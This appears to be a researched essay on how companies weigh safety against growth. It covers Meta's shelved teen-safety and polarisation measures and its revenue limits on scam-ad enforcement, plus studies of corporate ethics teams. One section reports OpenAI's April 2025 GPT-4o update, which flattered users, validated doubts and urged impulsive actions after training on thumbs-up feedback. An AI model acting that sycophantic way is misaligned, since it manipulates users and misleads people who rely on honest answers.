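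This is one anonymous employee's recollection, so it does not show how many people changed what they worked on. Staff who care about the unmeasured task may also leave. The districts' brief describes a team that built a model to find posts likely to make people feel bad about their looks, so that Instagram could stop recommending those posts to at-risk teenagers. A former colleague testified that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, did not approve the project, and that its data scientist and data engineer then quit because they felt they could not make a difference.

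### The polarisation task force

Chris Cox, then Facebook's chief product officer, championed the most ambitious early attempt to change what the platform rewarded. *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) describes the work, drawing on internal documents and people familiar with it. Over much of 2017 and 2018, a task force called Common Ground and the new integrity teams studied whether Facebook was driving people apart. One slide from 2018 read, "Our algorithms exploit the human brain's attraction to divisiveness."

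Common Ground's members wanted to reduce the vilification of opponents, not change anyone's opinions, and their proposals were fairly mild. If two parents in a parenting group fought about vaccines, the moderators could move the argument into a temporary subgroup. Facebook could also recommend a wider range of groups than people would ordinarily encounter. In mid-2018 the team warned that such features might lower engagement and described some of them as "antigrowth". Most of the proposals went no further, and the team disbanded.

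An integrity team led by Carlos Gomez Uribe, who had run Netflix's recommendation system, got a little further. Facebook's engagement measures gave a user who liked, shared or commented on 1,500 posts more influence over the algorithms than one who engaged with 15. The most active accounts were also far more partisan than average, and some were online for up to 20 hours a day, which suggested that they were run by bots or by people working in shifts. Uribe's proposal, "Sparing Sharing", would have reduced the spread of posts that these accounts disproportionately favoured.

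Joel Kaplan, the policy chief, and other executives objected that the proposal could hurt innocent enthusiasts. Kaplan asked what would happen to a Girl Scout troop that shared heavily to sell cookies, according to people familiar with his comments. He later said he did not remember the example but had worried about publishers with enthusiastic followers. Zuckerberg heard both sides in a short meeting and told the team to go ahead but cut the weighting by 80 per cent. People briefed on the meeting said he also asked the team not to bring him something like that again.

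A growth test explains only part of this. The "antigrowth" label came from the task force itself, and the executive objections that Horwitz and Seetharaman report were mostly about paternalism, fairness to heavy users and the effect on conservatives. Every significant new integrity change to ranking needed approval from the policy, legal, marketing and public relations departments as well as from engineering managers, in a process staff nicknamed "Eat Your Veggies". Lindsey Shepard, who helped set it up, said it answered a reasonable concern that overzealous engineers might let their politics influence the platform. Facebook's *Investments to Fight Polarization* (2020) defended the process as a way to anticipate unintended uses of new products, and said the company had reduced polarising content "sometimes at the expense of revenues". Some measures survived, including penalties for publishers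 that repeatedly shared false news.

### The 2020 memo on ranking

An April 2020 memo is closer to a direct statement of the launch rule. In 2018, Facebook reorganised its news feed around "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, a score based on activity such as comments, reactions and reshares. The company presented MSI as a way to favour exchanges between friends and family.

Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on false and divisive content, took several possible changes to Zuckerberg. One would have removed the algorithm's boost for posts likely to be reshared in long chains. Afterwards, she wrote in a memo to colleagues that "Mark doesn't think we could go broad" with the change. He was open to testing it, she wrote, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." The memo became public through Frances Haugen, a former employee.

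In the formula, t is whatever loss of MSI counts as "material," and the test as worded does not depend on how much false content the change would stop. The memo is Stepanov's paraphrase of one conversation, and Zuckerberg's answer was not final. Nearly a year and a half later, Facebook announced that it was gradually expanding a similar fix. Still, Facebook had introduced MSI as an improvement on raw engagement, and it was now a reason to reject changes that would reduce false content.

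### Hidden like counts

Project Daisy, Instagram's plan to hide like counts on posts, is harder to dismiss as unproven than some safety measures that executives rejected. The districts' brief quotes internal research in which Daisy produced a statistically significant drop in how often both teenagers and older users compared their likes with other people's. Zuckerberg agreed that there was "something nice about not quantifying" likes but was not convinced that a full launch would be positive.

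After tests in early 2020, Meta shelved the plan. One document put the loss at 0.29 per cent of time spent and 1 per cent of advertising revenue. In 2021 Instagram released Daisy as an option that users had to find and switch on, and 0.72 per cent did. One employee wrote that the company had made the bar for improvements in well-being "too high to be achievable".

Daisy led people to compare likes less often, a real but modest benefit, since this did not necessarily make them much happier. An executive could reasonably ask for stronger evidence before accepting the tradeoff. But an optional control that fewer than one user in a hundred adopts has almost no effect on growth or well-being, so launching it is weak evidence of what the company was willing to give up.

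### Private accounts for teenagers

The longest case in the brief is about whether teenagers' Instagram accounts should be private by default, so that strangers could not easily contact them. In autumn 2019 a Meta researcher interviewed users in Los Angeles, and almost all of them favored this default for younger and new users. The researcher recommended the change, along with limits on tags, mentions and group messages from strangers.

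Meta asked its growth team to estimate how a stricter default for teenagers would affect engagement. "This will likely smash engagement," one member wrote. By spring 2020 the team had concluded that the change would lose 1.5 million monthly active teenagers a year. In April leaders told the well-being researchers that the default would not change. The researchers privately disagreed but published an internal note supporting the decision, which argued that strict defaults would stop new users from making good connections with people they did not know.

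Meta reconsidered the question in August 2020. The policy, legal, communications, privacy and well-being teams all recommended "Launch Now". Only the growth team recommended "Don't Launch (Now)", and it predicted a 2.2 per cent loss of daily teenage users within five years. Meta did not launch, and the reason later given in internal messages was that "the growth impact was too high".

Meta had also estimated that the default would eliminate 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day in Instagram's direct messages, or about two billion a year. That is roughly 1,300 for each of the 1.5 million teenagers who would be lost a year. Under the second launch rule, a company that accepted both estimates and still rejected the default would be valuing one monthly user above 1,300 of those interactions. The comparison is rough because both numbers are forecasts and an unwanted interaction can be anything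 from spam to grooming. The districts describe all two billion as contact between adults and minors, though they first introduce the daily figure only as unwanted interactions.

Meta's *Beyond the Headlines* (2026) lists the steps that followed. In 2021 the company restricted adults from starting private chats with teenagers they were not connected to. It also announced private accounts by default for new users under 16 in the United States, and under 18 in some countries, and encouraged existing users under 16 to switch. Instagram's former head of safety and well-being testified that this was not a true default, because new users had to choose a setting on a screen with "private" already selected. She said Meta knew this would produce fewer private accounts and chose it because of growth. In February 2022 an internal review found that half the message requests to teenagers still came from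 adults, partly because the restriction did not cover senders whose age Meta could not predict. Meta introduced private settings for all teenagers in late 2024.

Meta treated Take a Break, a reminder to stop after a long session, in a similar way. The responsible team could not even test it as a default for new teenage users. Leaders saw this as a "one-way door" because withdrawing a safety feature after launch would look bad. Meta released the reminder as an option. George Volichenko, a former data scientist on Instagram's well-being team, told a jury in 2026 that the company had rejected a proposal to switch it on by default because doing so would hurt core metrics, according to The Next Web's *Meta refused to switch a teen safety tool on by default*. He also said that roughly two in 1,000 weekly teenage users adopted Instagram's features for limiting excessive use.

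Mosseri testified that low uptake became "entirely moot" once Meta made the reminder a default in late 2024. A lawyer for Colorado pointed out that the states had already sued by then, Michigan Public (2026) reports. Meta had responded in 2023 that the states' complaint used "selective quotes and cherry-picked documents", according to a statement quoted in JURIST's *NYT and WSJ* (2023). The company said it had more than 30 tools to support teenagers and parents.

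No court has decided which account is right. In June 2026 the judge refused to rule for Meta without a trial because too many facts were in dispute. The trial ended in August with a settlement with 47 states (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). Under the terms reported in Daily Journal's *Meta reaches $17B settlement over youth mental health harms*, teenagers will have a default limit of two hours a day across Instagram and Facebook for five years, then one hour. By default, they will also receive no notifications during school hours. Defaults of this kind had difficulty passing Meta's own tests in the past.

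### What experiments are good for

There are still good reasons to test safety measures before launch. People often use a product less because a change has made it slow, confusing or annoying, and an A/B test can reveal that before the change reaches a billion people. A fall in engagement can also mean that a safety measure is blocking things people value. Although it suited their managers, the researchers' point about teenagers making friends with strangers who share their interests had some merit.

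A well-intentioned safety feature may not work. Take a Break sounded helpful, but measurement showed that hardly anyone used it. Even Mosseri said that its pop-ups "helped, but not nearly as much as we hoped". One Meta employee complained that the version of private-by-default launched in 2021 had badly hurt teenage engagement with "no detectable benefit on integrity metrics". Only a better test could show whether the measure failed, the company watered it down, or the metrics were too weak to register a benefit.

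Daisy's supporters had a strong case because they had run experiments. Tests can therefore help a safety team when somebody has chosen a measure of harm in advance, recruited enough people to detect a change in it, and agreed how much growth to give up for the benefit. The launch rule provides none of these. But even a careful test can mislead when users enjoy the thing that harms them.

### Flattery in ChatGPT

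In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

Training was part of the cause. OpenAI scores a model's responses with several reward signals and trains it to produce more of the responses that score well. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, and OpenAI believes the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

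The model then went through automated evaluations, hands-on testing by experts, safety checks and a small A/B test. The automated evaluations generally looked good. The safety checks that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and none of the launch evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance but had not made this work part of the launch process. In the A/B test, which measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

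Testers were uneasy about the new version but users liked it, and OpenAI decided to launch. It later called this "the wrong call". The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began fully restoring the previous version. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

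Testing more people would not have helped, because if people reward flattery, a larger sample only makes the company more confident in the wrong answer. Running the test for longer might have helped. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's admission that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

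Unlike in the Facebook cases, nobody at OpenAI is known to have measured a harm and then accepted it for the sake of growth. The testers had not specifically flagged flattery, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI does not mention a target for users or engagement in its account, although a company describing its own mistake has little reason to volunteer one. The account is better evidence that favourable numbers can outweigh an unquantified concern than that executives knowingly put growth first.

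OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and, in some cases, an early trial with volunteers. It also said it would treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". Good growth results alone would therefore not be enough to justify a launch. The company did not say who would decide when a tester's unease was serious enough to stop a release.

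## Limits on the revenue a safety team may cost

Private accounts and hidden like counts mainly reduce the time users spend on Meta's platforms. But removing a scam ad means turning away a paying customer, so the company can immediately calculate the revenue it would lose.

Most of what outsiders know about that cost comes from internal Meta documents that Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham described for Reuters in November and December 2025. The Pulitzer Prizes honoured the series and reproduce the articles. Late in 2024, Meta's staff projected that 10.1 per cent of the year's revenue, about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams, illegal gambling and other banned goods and services. They also estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, which showed clear signs of fraud, and that these ads brought in about $7 billion a year.

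Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called the 10.1 per cent estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He also said the documents gave a selective view of the company's work. According to Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem*, Meta put the true share below 10 per cent but gave no figure.

### From a fraud score to a ban

Advertisers on Facebook and Instagram bid against each other in an automated auction. Before the bidding, Meta's software estimates the probability that an advertiser is committing fraud. Horwitz reports that Meta bans the advertiser only if that probability is at least 95 per cent. A likely scammer who scores lower can still advertise but must pay more to win an auction.

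Under the formula that Facebook's fairness researchers used for removing posts, a 95 per cent threshold means banning one honest advertiser counts as much as missing 19 fraudulent ones. If a hundred advertisers were each scored as 90 per cent likely to be fraudulent, all would keep their accounts, although about 90 would be frauds if the scores were accurate.

A high threshold is defensible, because a wrongful ban can ruin a small shop that finds most of its customers on Instagram. The formula also allows only two choices, but Meta added a third in 2024 when it introduced higher prices, which it calls "penalty bids."

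In a hypothetical auction, an honest shop bids $10 for a slot, and the penalty means a suspected scammer must pay 50 per cent more, or $15, to beat it. A scam that would earn $12 from the slot is no longer worth running, so the shop wins, but a scam that would earn $20 is still profitable, and Meta receives about $5 more than it would have without the penalty. The penalty therefore drives out the least profitable scams and increases what Meta earns from each one that remains.

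Stone said the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive. He said tests in the following months showed fewer reports of scams and a slight fall in total ad revenue, which would mean Meta accepted some loss. Santa Clara County in California sued the company in May 2026. According to BLB&G's *Santa Clara County Counsel Files Landmark Civil Prosecution* (2026), the county alleges that Meta profits from fraud by charging scammers higher prices instead of stopping their ads.

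Meta also used penalty bids on at least one advertiser whose conduct it had already checked. Beijing Tengze Technology was among its 200 largest advertisers worldwide, and in 2024 Meta found that more than half of the firm's ads broke its rules against deceptive practices. Meta charged the firm more for ads. It told Reuters that it later cut ties with the firm, but did not say when.

Meta blocked a small advertiser only after flagging it for financial fraud at least eight times, while some big spenders, known as "High Value Accounts", could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked. Part of this difference may be justified, since an account that runs 100,000 ads will get more mistaken strikes than one that runs 50. But Meta could have allowed for that by looking at the proportion of an account's ads that broke the rules.

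### The 0.15 per cent limit

In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted questionable advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15 per cent of its total revenue, according to a document from February of that year. The manager in charge wrote, "Let's be cautious," and added, "We have specific revenue guardrails." Revenue lost by mistakenly blocking honest advertisers also counted towards the limit.

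Meta's revenue for those six months was about $90 billion, so the limit came to about $135 million. That was less than 4 per cent of the $3.5 billion that Meta estimated it earned every six months from scam ads that presented "higher legal risk", such as those impersonating a brand or a public figure.

These two amounts may not be directly comparable. When Meta removes an ad and another bidder takes the slot, the company loses only the difference between the two bids. If the limit applied to that difference, the team could have removed far more than $135 million worth of scams. The Reuters articles do not specify which loss Meta counted. In 2025 the company removed four fraudulent campaigns that had been bringing in $67 million a month. If all of that revenue had counted toward the limit, those four alone would have used it up in about two months.

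Stone said that the 0.15 per cent came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. That is possible, because finance staff have to forecast what enforcement will cost. But the manager told the team to be cautious and called the figures guardrails. Staff who hear that from their manager will probably treat the number as a limit, even if it began as a forecast.

Unlike a case-by-case trade-off, a revenue cap is set before anyone knows how large the harm will be. If scams double between January and June, the limit is still $135 million, and once the team's bans have cost that much, it cannot ban even the worst advertiser left. The launch rule for product changes also ignores the size of the benefit, but it judges each change separately, whereas under a cap each ban reduces the revenue that later bans may cost.

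Counting lost revenue from honest ads against the limit also pushes the team to focus on advertisers that are almost certainly fraudulent. With a loss of $135 million, the team stops about $128 million of scams if 95 per cent of the revenue it blocks is fraudulent, but only $108 million if it pursues more doubtful advertisers and the share falls to 80 per cent.

Meta had good reasons to want some limit. Overly strict software can cut off thousands of honest businesses, and managers worried in 2025 that banning ads would cause a sudden drop in revenue and make the company's projections wrong. But a limit only on revenue lost by mistakenly banning honest advertisers would have protected those businesses without restricting how many scammers the team could ban.

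### Meta's larger target

Meta planned much bigger cuts than the limit seems to allow. In October 2024 executives presented Zuckerberg with what they called a moderate approach, which concentrated on countries where they feared regulators would act soon. After the meeting, they settled on reducing the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1 per cent in 2024 to 7.3 per cent by the end of 2025, with targets of 6 per cent for 2026 and 5.8 per cent for 2027.

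The first step is a cut of 2.8 percentage points, nearly 19 times the 0.15 per cent limit. On half-year revenue of $90 billion, that is about $2.5 billion.

Several things could explain the mismatch. The limit covered one team for six months, and other teams and penalty bids could also reduce scams. Honest advertisers might have bought much of the vacated space. Meta's revenue also grew, from $164.5 billion in 2024 to more than $200 billion in 2025, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). If banned ads had brought in the same amount in both years, their share would have fallen to about 8.3 per cent without any reduction in scams. Meta would have needed to cut that income by only about an eighth to reach 7.3 per cent for the year.

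The mismatch is therefore evidence against the simplest reading of the limit, that Meta refused to lose more than $135 million in any way. It cannot show whether the vetting team left scammers alone because of the limit, and it does not prove that executives were insincere about the target. However, a target set as a share of revenue is easier to meet when the rest of the business is growing.

### Comparing fines with revenue

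Meta's staff also compared the income from scams with the likely penalties. They regarded fines as certain and expected them to be up to $1 billion. The ads with higher legal risk earned that much in less than two months. In a document from November 2024, staff concluded that this income almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads". According to the same document, leaders had decided to increase advertiser vetting only when regulators were about to act. Stone said that this was not company policy.

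Companies routinely estimate their legal exposure, so the comparison alone does not prove that Meta chose to pay fines and keep the revenue. Its handling of identity checks is stronger evidence. Staff estimated that verifying every advertiser would cost about $2 billion, and that blocking unverified ones could eventually cost up to 4.8 per cent of revenue, 32 times the vetting team's limit. They acknowledged that such checks reduce scams. Meta still decided to accept universal verification only where the law required it, a stance described in the documents as "reactive only".

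In 2024 Taiwan's regulators told Meta that they would fine it $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's total profits in Taiwan, and it rushed to verify advertisers before the deadline. A fine for each ad grows with the number of ads, whereas a single settlement may be small compared with the revenue from scams.

Taiwan's digital ministry reported that scam ads involving investments fell by 96 per cent. Verification was not the only cause, since Taiwan also built its own system to scan ads and a portal for citizens' reports. Meta's tests showed that verification immediately reduced scam ads by up to 29 per cent in the places that required it. Some of the blocked ads then went to users in other countries. The revenue moved with them, and staff noted that "this would go for harm as well".

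### The China anti-scam team

China blocks Facebook and Instagram but lets Chinese companies advertise on them to people abroad. Their ads brought Meta $18.4 billion in 2024. Meta calculated that about 19 per cent of its China revenue came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content, and it created a special team to reduce this. The share fell to 9 per cent during the second half of the year. At 2024 sales, a cut of that size would remove about $1.8 billion of banned advertising a year, or 1.1 per cent of Meta's worldwide revenue, not counting revenue from any ads that replaced it.

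Late in 2024 Meta asked the team to pause its work, "as a result of Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck", according to an internal document. Horwitz and Tham report that the company then disbanded the team and shelved other measures that had worked in internal tests. It also lifted a freeze on new Chinese ad agencies. Half of the advertising from the newly admitted agencies broke Meta's safety rules. Stone said the company restored the freeze before the end of the year. By mid-2025, banned ads were back to about 16 per cent of China revenue.

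Stone said that the team had always been temporary and that Zuckerberg had not ordered it shut down. He said Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere, including in China. *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals 'disappointing' ad fraud epidemic* (Lazarus, 2025) also reports Stone's claim that the teams had doubled their goal for reducing fraud. Reuters could not establish exactly what Zuckerberg had done. A temporary team makes sense if its results last, but this team's results mostly disappeared within months.

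In February 2025, managers also stopped trying to make Chinese ads as clean as those from the rest of the world and sought only to "maintain the % of global harm" from China. Stone said the decision was part of an effort to focus resources on the highest-risk harms worldwide.

An exchange in May 2025 is better evidence of motive than the end of the team, because an employee gave the reason. Staff had found 800 accounts that ran $28 million of banned ads in a month. More than three-quarters of the spending came from accounts that had special protection through Meta's Chinese partner agencies. When software flagged one of these accounts' ads, Meta kept showing it until a person had reviewed it, which could take days.

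One employee asked whether Meta would punish the partners. A colleague answered no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing only the accounts behind $2.8 million of the monthly total, but wanted to confirm first that colleagues working on ad growth would not object. Meta told Reuters that these figures were not final and that it had removed many dozens of accounts. Rob Leathern, who used to run Facebook's business integrity operations, told Lazarus that a company could measure each partner's violations and "just fire your worst-performing customers".

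### Scam ads in 2026

Meta has since partly moved away from its "reactive only" stance. In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it wanted verified advertisers to bring in 90 per cent of its ad revenue by the end of the year, up from 70 per cent. The rest would come from low-risk businesses such as local ice cream shops. Asked why the goal was not 100 per cent, the company told The Record that verification works best as part of a "multi-layered, risk-based approach". But a tenth of Meta's revenue is about $20 billion a year, more than its staff's estimate of revenue from all banned ads in 2024, so the unverified share could still include many banned ads if Meta misjudges which advertisers are low-risk.

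Meta's *Scams Are Bad for Business* (2025) argues that fraud undermines trust in the company's whole advertising business, and reports that user complaints about scam ads fell by more than half in 15 months. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) adds that the company removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92 per cent of them before anyone reported them. Neither figure measures how many scams users still see, and complaints can also fall because people give up on reporting. In 2023 staff estimated that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96 per cent of valid reports about fraudulent messages.

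Some of Meta's recent anti-scam work costs it little revenue. Meta's *Leading Tech Companies Join Global Law Enforcement in Major Crackdown* (2026) describes an October 2026 operation against West African scam networks by Meta, 14 other technology companies and police from ten countries.

In February a bipartisan group in the US House of Representatives, the Stop Scams Caucus (2026), wrote to Zuckerberg with concerns about the enforcement thresholds and asked what Meta spends on preventing fraud. Santa Clara County's lawsuit alleges that Meta limited its anti-scam work to protect revenue, Quartz (2026) reports. In October Rhode Island became the first state to sue over scam ads, according to *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*, from the Rhode Island Attorney General's Office. Both lawsuits repeat figures that Reuters had published, so neither independently confirms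 those figures.

A European Union fine could exceed Meta's estimated annual revenue from higher-risk scam ads. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission announced a provisional finding that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) faults the company for failing to assess and reduce the risk from scam ads, and proposes advertiser verification as one remedy. The maximum fine is 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. On revenue of $200 billion that would be $12 billion, compared with the $1 billion in fines that Meta's staff had expected and the $7 billion a year they attributed to higher-risk scam ads. ABC News reports that Meta "firmly" rejected the findings. The company can still contest them, and any fine could be much smaller.

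## Why ethics staff advise and rarely decide

The team that vetted advertisers at Meta could ban scammers as long as it stayed within its revenue limit. Most staff on responsible AI teams have less power. They test a model, report what could go wrong and recommend changes, but a product manager decides whether to make them.

### Approval from outside, business as usual inside

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan published a theory that many researchers now apply to AI ethics teams. An organisation needs the approval of governments, customers and the public, and it can win some of that approval by setting up the offices and procedures people expect of a responsible organisation. These may interfere with its main work, so the organisation can keep them in place without letting them change that work, which sociologists call decoupling.

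Schools are a common example. A head teacher can announce a new teaching policy but is rarely in the classroom to see whether teachers follow it. The school may also avoid measuring the results closely, so nobody finds out whether the policy worked.

The theory predicts that ethics teams at technology companies will multiply after a scandal and that few companies will check whether the teams change any products. It also predicts that the people who made product decisions before will keep making them, and that ethics staff will have to rely on personal relationships because no formal rule makes anyone listen to them.

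The sociologists Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished between two kinds of gap. A company that publishes fairness principles but never tests a model has a gap between policy and practice. If every team fills in a fairness assessment but no product changes as a result, the company follows its policy but has a gap between practice and purpose. Bromley and Powell thought the second kind was becoming more common because outsiders now treat a broken promise as a moral failure. They expected it mainly where results are hard to measure. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues consider AI ethics a likely case.

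Critics often use a harsher term, "ethics washing". *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, uses it for cases in which ethics becomes "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint". The term usually implies a motive, whereas decoupling can happen even when everyone means well. Ethics workers told Ali and colleagues that the engineers and product managers they dealt with were mostly agreeable and happy to take part. The ethics workers ran into difficulty when they wanted their recommendations carried out, which fits decoupling better than deliberate deception.

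When a law is vague, companies can benefit from decoupling their formal procedures from their actual practices. The legal sociologist Lauren Edelman found that American employers set up personnel procedures in response to anti-discrimination law, which did not specify what they had to do. Courts gradually came to accept these procedures as evidence of compliance, even if the employers' underlying practices had not changed. The law professor Ari Waldman found a similar pattern in privacy. The GDPR, for example, lets a company process personal data for its "legitimate interests" but gives little detail on what those are, so the company's own lawyers and privacy staff define them first.

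Scholars call this symbolic compliance, meaning that a company adopts reviews and documents that satisfy a regulator but barely change the company's practices or risks. Deng and colleagues suspect it has already begun in responsible AI.

*Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) helps explain why even sincere staff may end up with a narrow job. It draws on interviews with 17 people who were responsible for ethics at large technology companies or had made it a personal mission. Nearly all cited outside pressure as a main reason their roles existed, yet they had to respond to that pressure with methods that suited the existing business.

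Metcalf and colleagues warn that three long-standing industry commitments could absorb ethics work: meritocracy, technological solutionism and market fundamentalism. If the most talented engineers can work out any problem, they hardly need an ethics specialist. If every problem has a technical fix, ethics becomes a toolkit or a checklist. If market success is the final test, ethics work has to show a financial benefit. One interviewee said that it "never makes you money but ethics can save you a lot of money". When ethics staff from different companies met, they nearly always discussed how to get some measure of ethics into employees' annual reviews.

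### From volunteers to formal reviews

The gap between policy and practice has narrowed since then. Early studies in Deng and colleagues' review describe developers who discovered bias "by happenstance", and staff whose employers told them to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities". Studies from 2024 and 2025 describe compulsory checklists, internal audits and steering committees, and some teams now look for bias while still deciding what a model should do. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they said people in the field had begun to take AI ethics more seriously.

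For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. Eleven did responsible AI work as volunteers, outside their official jobs, and 14 worked alone. Volunteers had trouble explaining the work in their performance evaluations. In several cases a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models about to launch. Managers mostly acted when they feared the press, so staff learned to ask in meetings, "What if ProPublica [an investigative news organisation] found out about ...?"

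Formal ethics jobs have not brought much authority. Deng and colleagues report that algorithm review boards are still fairly rare, and that existing ones often lack clear powers or a place in the development process. Ali and colleagues, who interviewed 25 people and spent about 40 hours at industry events in 2022, found that most ethics work still depended on individuals persuading their colleagues. In a 2023 interview with Ahlawat and colleagues, one person described a team that had its own engineers, designers and product managers "but we didn't have a product". Its members had to look around the company for other people's products to work on.

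A central team can also be easy to ignore. Ali and colleagues asked ten product managers at big technology firms about responsible AI. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. Six people from the researchers' own networks are far too few for an estimate, but the result is awkward for companies that advertise these teams to the public. The title of *Accessibility people, you go work on that thing of yours over there* (2025), a study of 25 AI practitioners at one large software company, illustrates how colleagues can set specialists apart.

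### One recommendation on its way to a launch

An applied scientist on an ethics team told Ahlawat and colleagues about most of the stages a recommendation goes through, though the account may draw on more than one launch. The scientist's company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures. When it asked the team to help with a high-priority product, it told them, "You have 3 months before we ship. It doesn't matter what you find or ..."

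Three months before launch is late to start an ethics review. Ali and colleagues found that product teams often consulted ethics staff when a model was already trained and nearly ready for release. At the design stage, a reviewer can suggest different training data or propose that the feature not use AI at all, which several interviewees thought was the right answer to one problem they had seen. Close to launch, collecting new data would delay the release, so the remaining options are mostly output filters, lists of blocked words and a smaller initial audience. One interviewee in Ahlawat and colleagues' study had learned to focus on fixes that a team could still apply at the end.

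Late fixes can be crude. Before publicly demonstrating its new products, one company added a blocklist that broke some of its other systems. The applied scientist estimated that product teams would choose "band-aid solutions" nine times out of ten if nobody from responsible AI was involved.

Reviewing every model early would take a lot of staff time. In *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (Wang, Datta and Dickerson, 2024), an interviewee at a large financial company said that 80 per cent of the models there were proofs of concept that never reached users. At that rate, reviewers would carry out five early reviews for each model the company released. It makes sense to wait until a project looks likely to survive, although by then the team has usually made its main choices.

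Reviewers also need access to the product. Some product teams did not give the scientist's colleagues direct access to the version users would get, so they could test it properly only by writing scripts to scrape its output. Another interviewee said teams sometimes kept release dates secret, which made reviews hard to plan.

The scientist's team also reviewed a generative AI product and wanted to restrict some sensitive inputs and outputs that people might misuse. The product team saw this function as an exciting selling point and refused to limit it. After some negotiation, the product team accepted the more cautious recommendations for other parts of the system but left the disputed function unchanged. Keeping it may still have been reasonable, since the account leaves out how likely or serious the misuse was.

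Product managers have the last word because they control the schedule and the money. If an ethics worker finds a problem in a dataset, fixing it means paying people to relabel the data, and the product team usually holds the budget. The manager's superiors are also waiting for the launch. A former ethics worker told Ali and colleagues that sometimes no vice-president would support the team when an ethical issue got in the way of a product. A director at another company had never consulted its fairness team. He said that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was "well-managed", although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the business for racial bias in its algorithms.

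Ethics staff have more control over measuring a problem than over fixing it. Measuring it doesn't conflict with anything the product team wants, whereas fixing it may delay the launch or remove a feature. A member of a team that had added a fairness metric to its company's A/B tests said that "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another". Interviewees at different companies also said that some of the faults that dominated the news after generative AI products came out were already known inside the company, but nobody had prioritized fixing them.

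### Which arguments persuade a product team

The most effective argument for a change is that the law requires it. One interviewee told Ahlawat and colleagues that if a single lawyer says so, "this will override any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement". The lawyer doesn't own the product either, so lack of ownership can't be the only reason ethics staff struggle. A legal requirement comes with a known enforcer and a possible fine, which a product manager can weigh against a delay, while an ethics worker can usually offer only a prediction.

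A weak legal case can also have some influence. An interviewee told Wang and colleagues that companies worry about lawsuits that are unlikely to succeed, because the other side may obtain embarrassing documents before the judge rules.

Staff also present ethical problems as faults in the product. Kate, a doctoral student who had worked in ethics roles at several companies, told Ali and colleagues that she very rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to engineers and instead offered to help them "make a better product". This framing is tactful, but it is often also accurate, since a speech-recognition system that fails for people with certain accents is both unfair and bad at recognising speech. Many of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed sincerely saw ethical problems as product faults.

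During a crisis, such as a scandal or a tense election, managers can ask ethics staff to act quickly and briefly give them unusual freedom to change models. Some of these changes last. One engineer's method for telling different kinds of sensitive content apart during high-risk periods led to a broader project on sensitive content.

Most arguments that fail concern harm that is uncertain or falls on society more than on customers. James, an intern at a company that depended on engagement, had to find evidence for slowing some things down on the platform. He told Ali and colleagues that his team had to show that the company would lose more money by doing nothing, and he never saw evidence that strong. Another engineer wanted to promote better local content for civic life, but the product team doubted that such a "little sliver of content" would "move their top line goals". Moss and Metcalf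 (2020) add that ethics staff have data only on a product's users, although they are supposed to consider its effects on everyone else.

A product manager who worked on fairness told Ahlawat and colleagues that when a measure would seriously hurt the product and there is no legal risk in the near future, "there's just virtually no way to get that work on the road today."

Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", after the minimum viable product, an early version with just enough features to release. Ethics staff get changes through when the law seems to require them, or when the changes improve the product for many users or help end a crisis. Knowing this, staff often scale back their requests before making them.

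Relying on these arguments can change what a team works on. One team studied how to explain algorithms to users until its managers moved it to legal compliance. A member said the team was now doing the right thing for the company "and not for the people who are actually going to be using these products". Appealing to product quality can also mislead. Executives at one social media company wanted to show less political content of every kind because they thought this would make the platform more entertaining. An integrity team had to point out that some civic information and news was valuable.

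### What staff can win without authority

Unlike most researchers, Wang and colleagues asked what had led companies to give responsible AI a higher priority. They interviewed 16 people at 13 companies between July and September 2023. All 16 mentioned fear of bad publicity, and several kept a list of other companies' failures to use in meetings.

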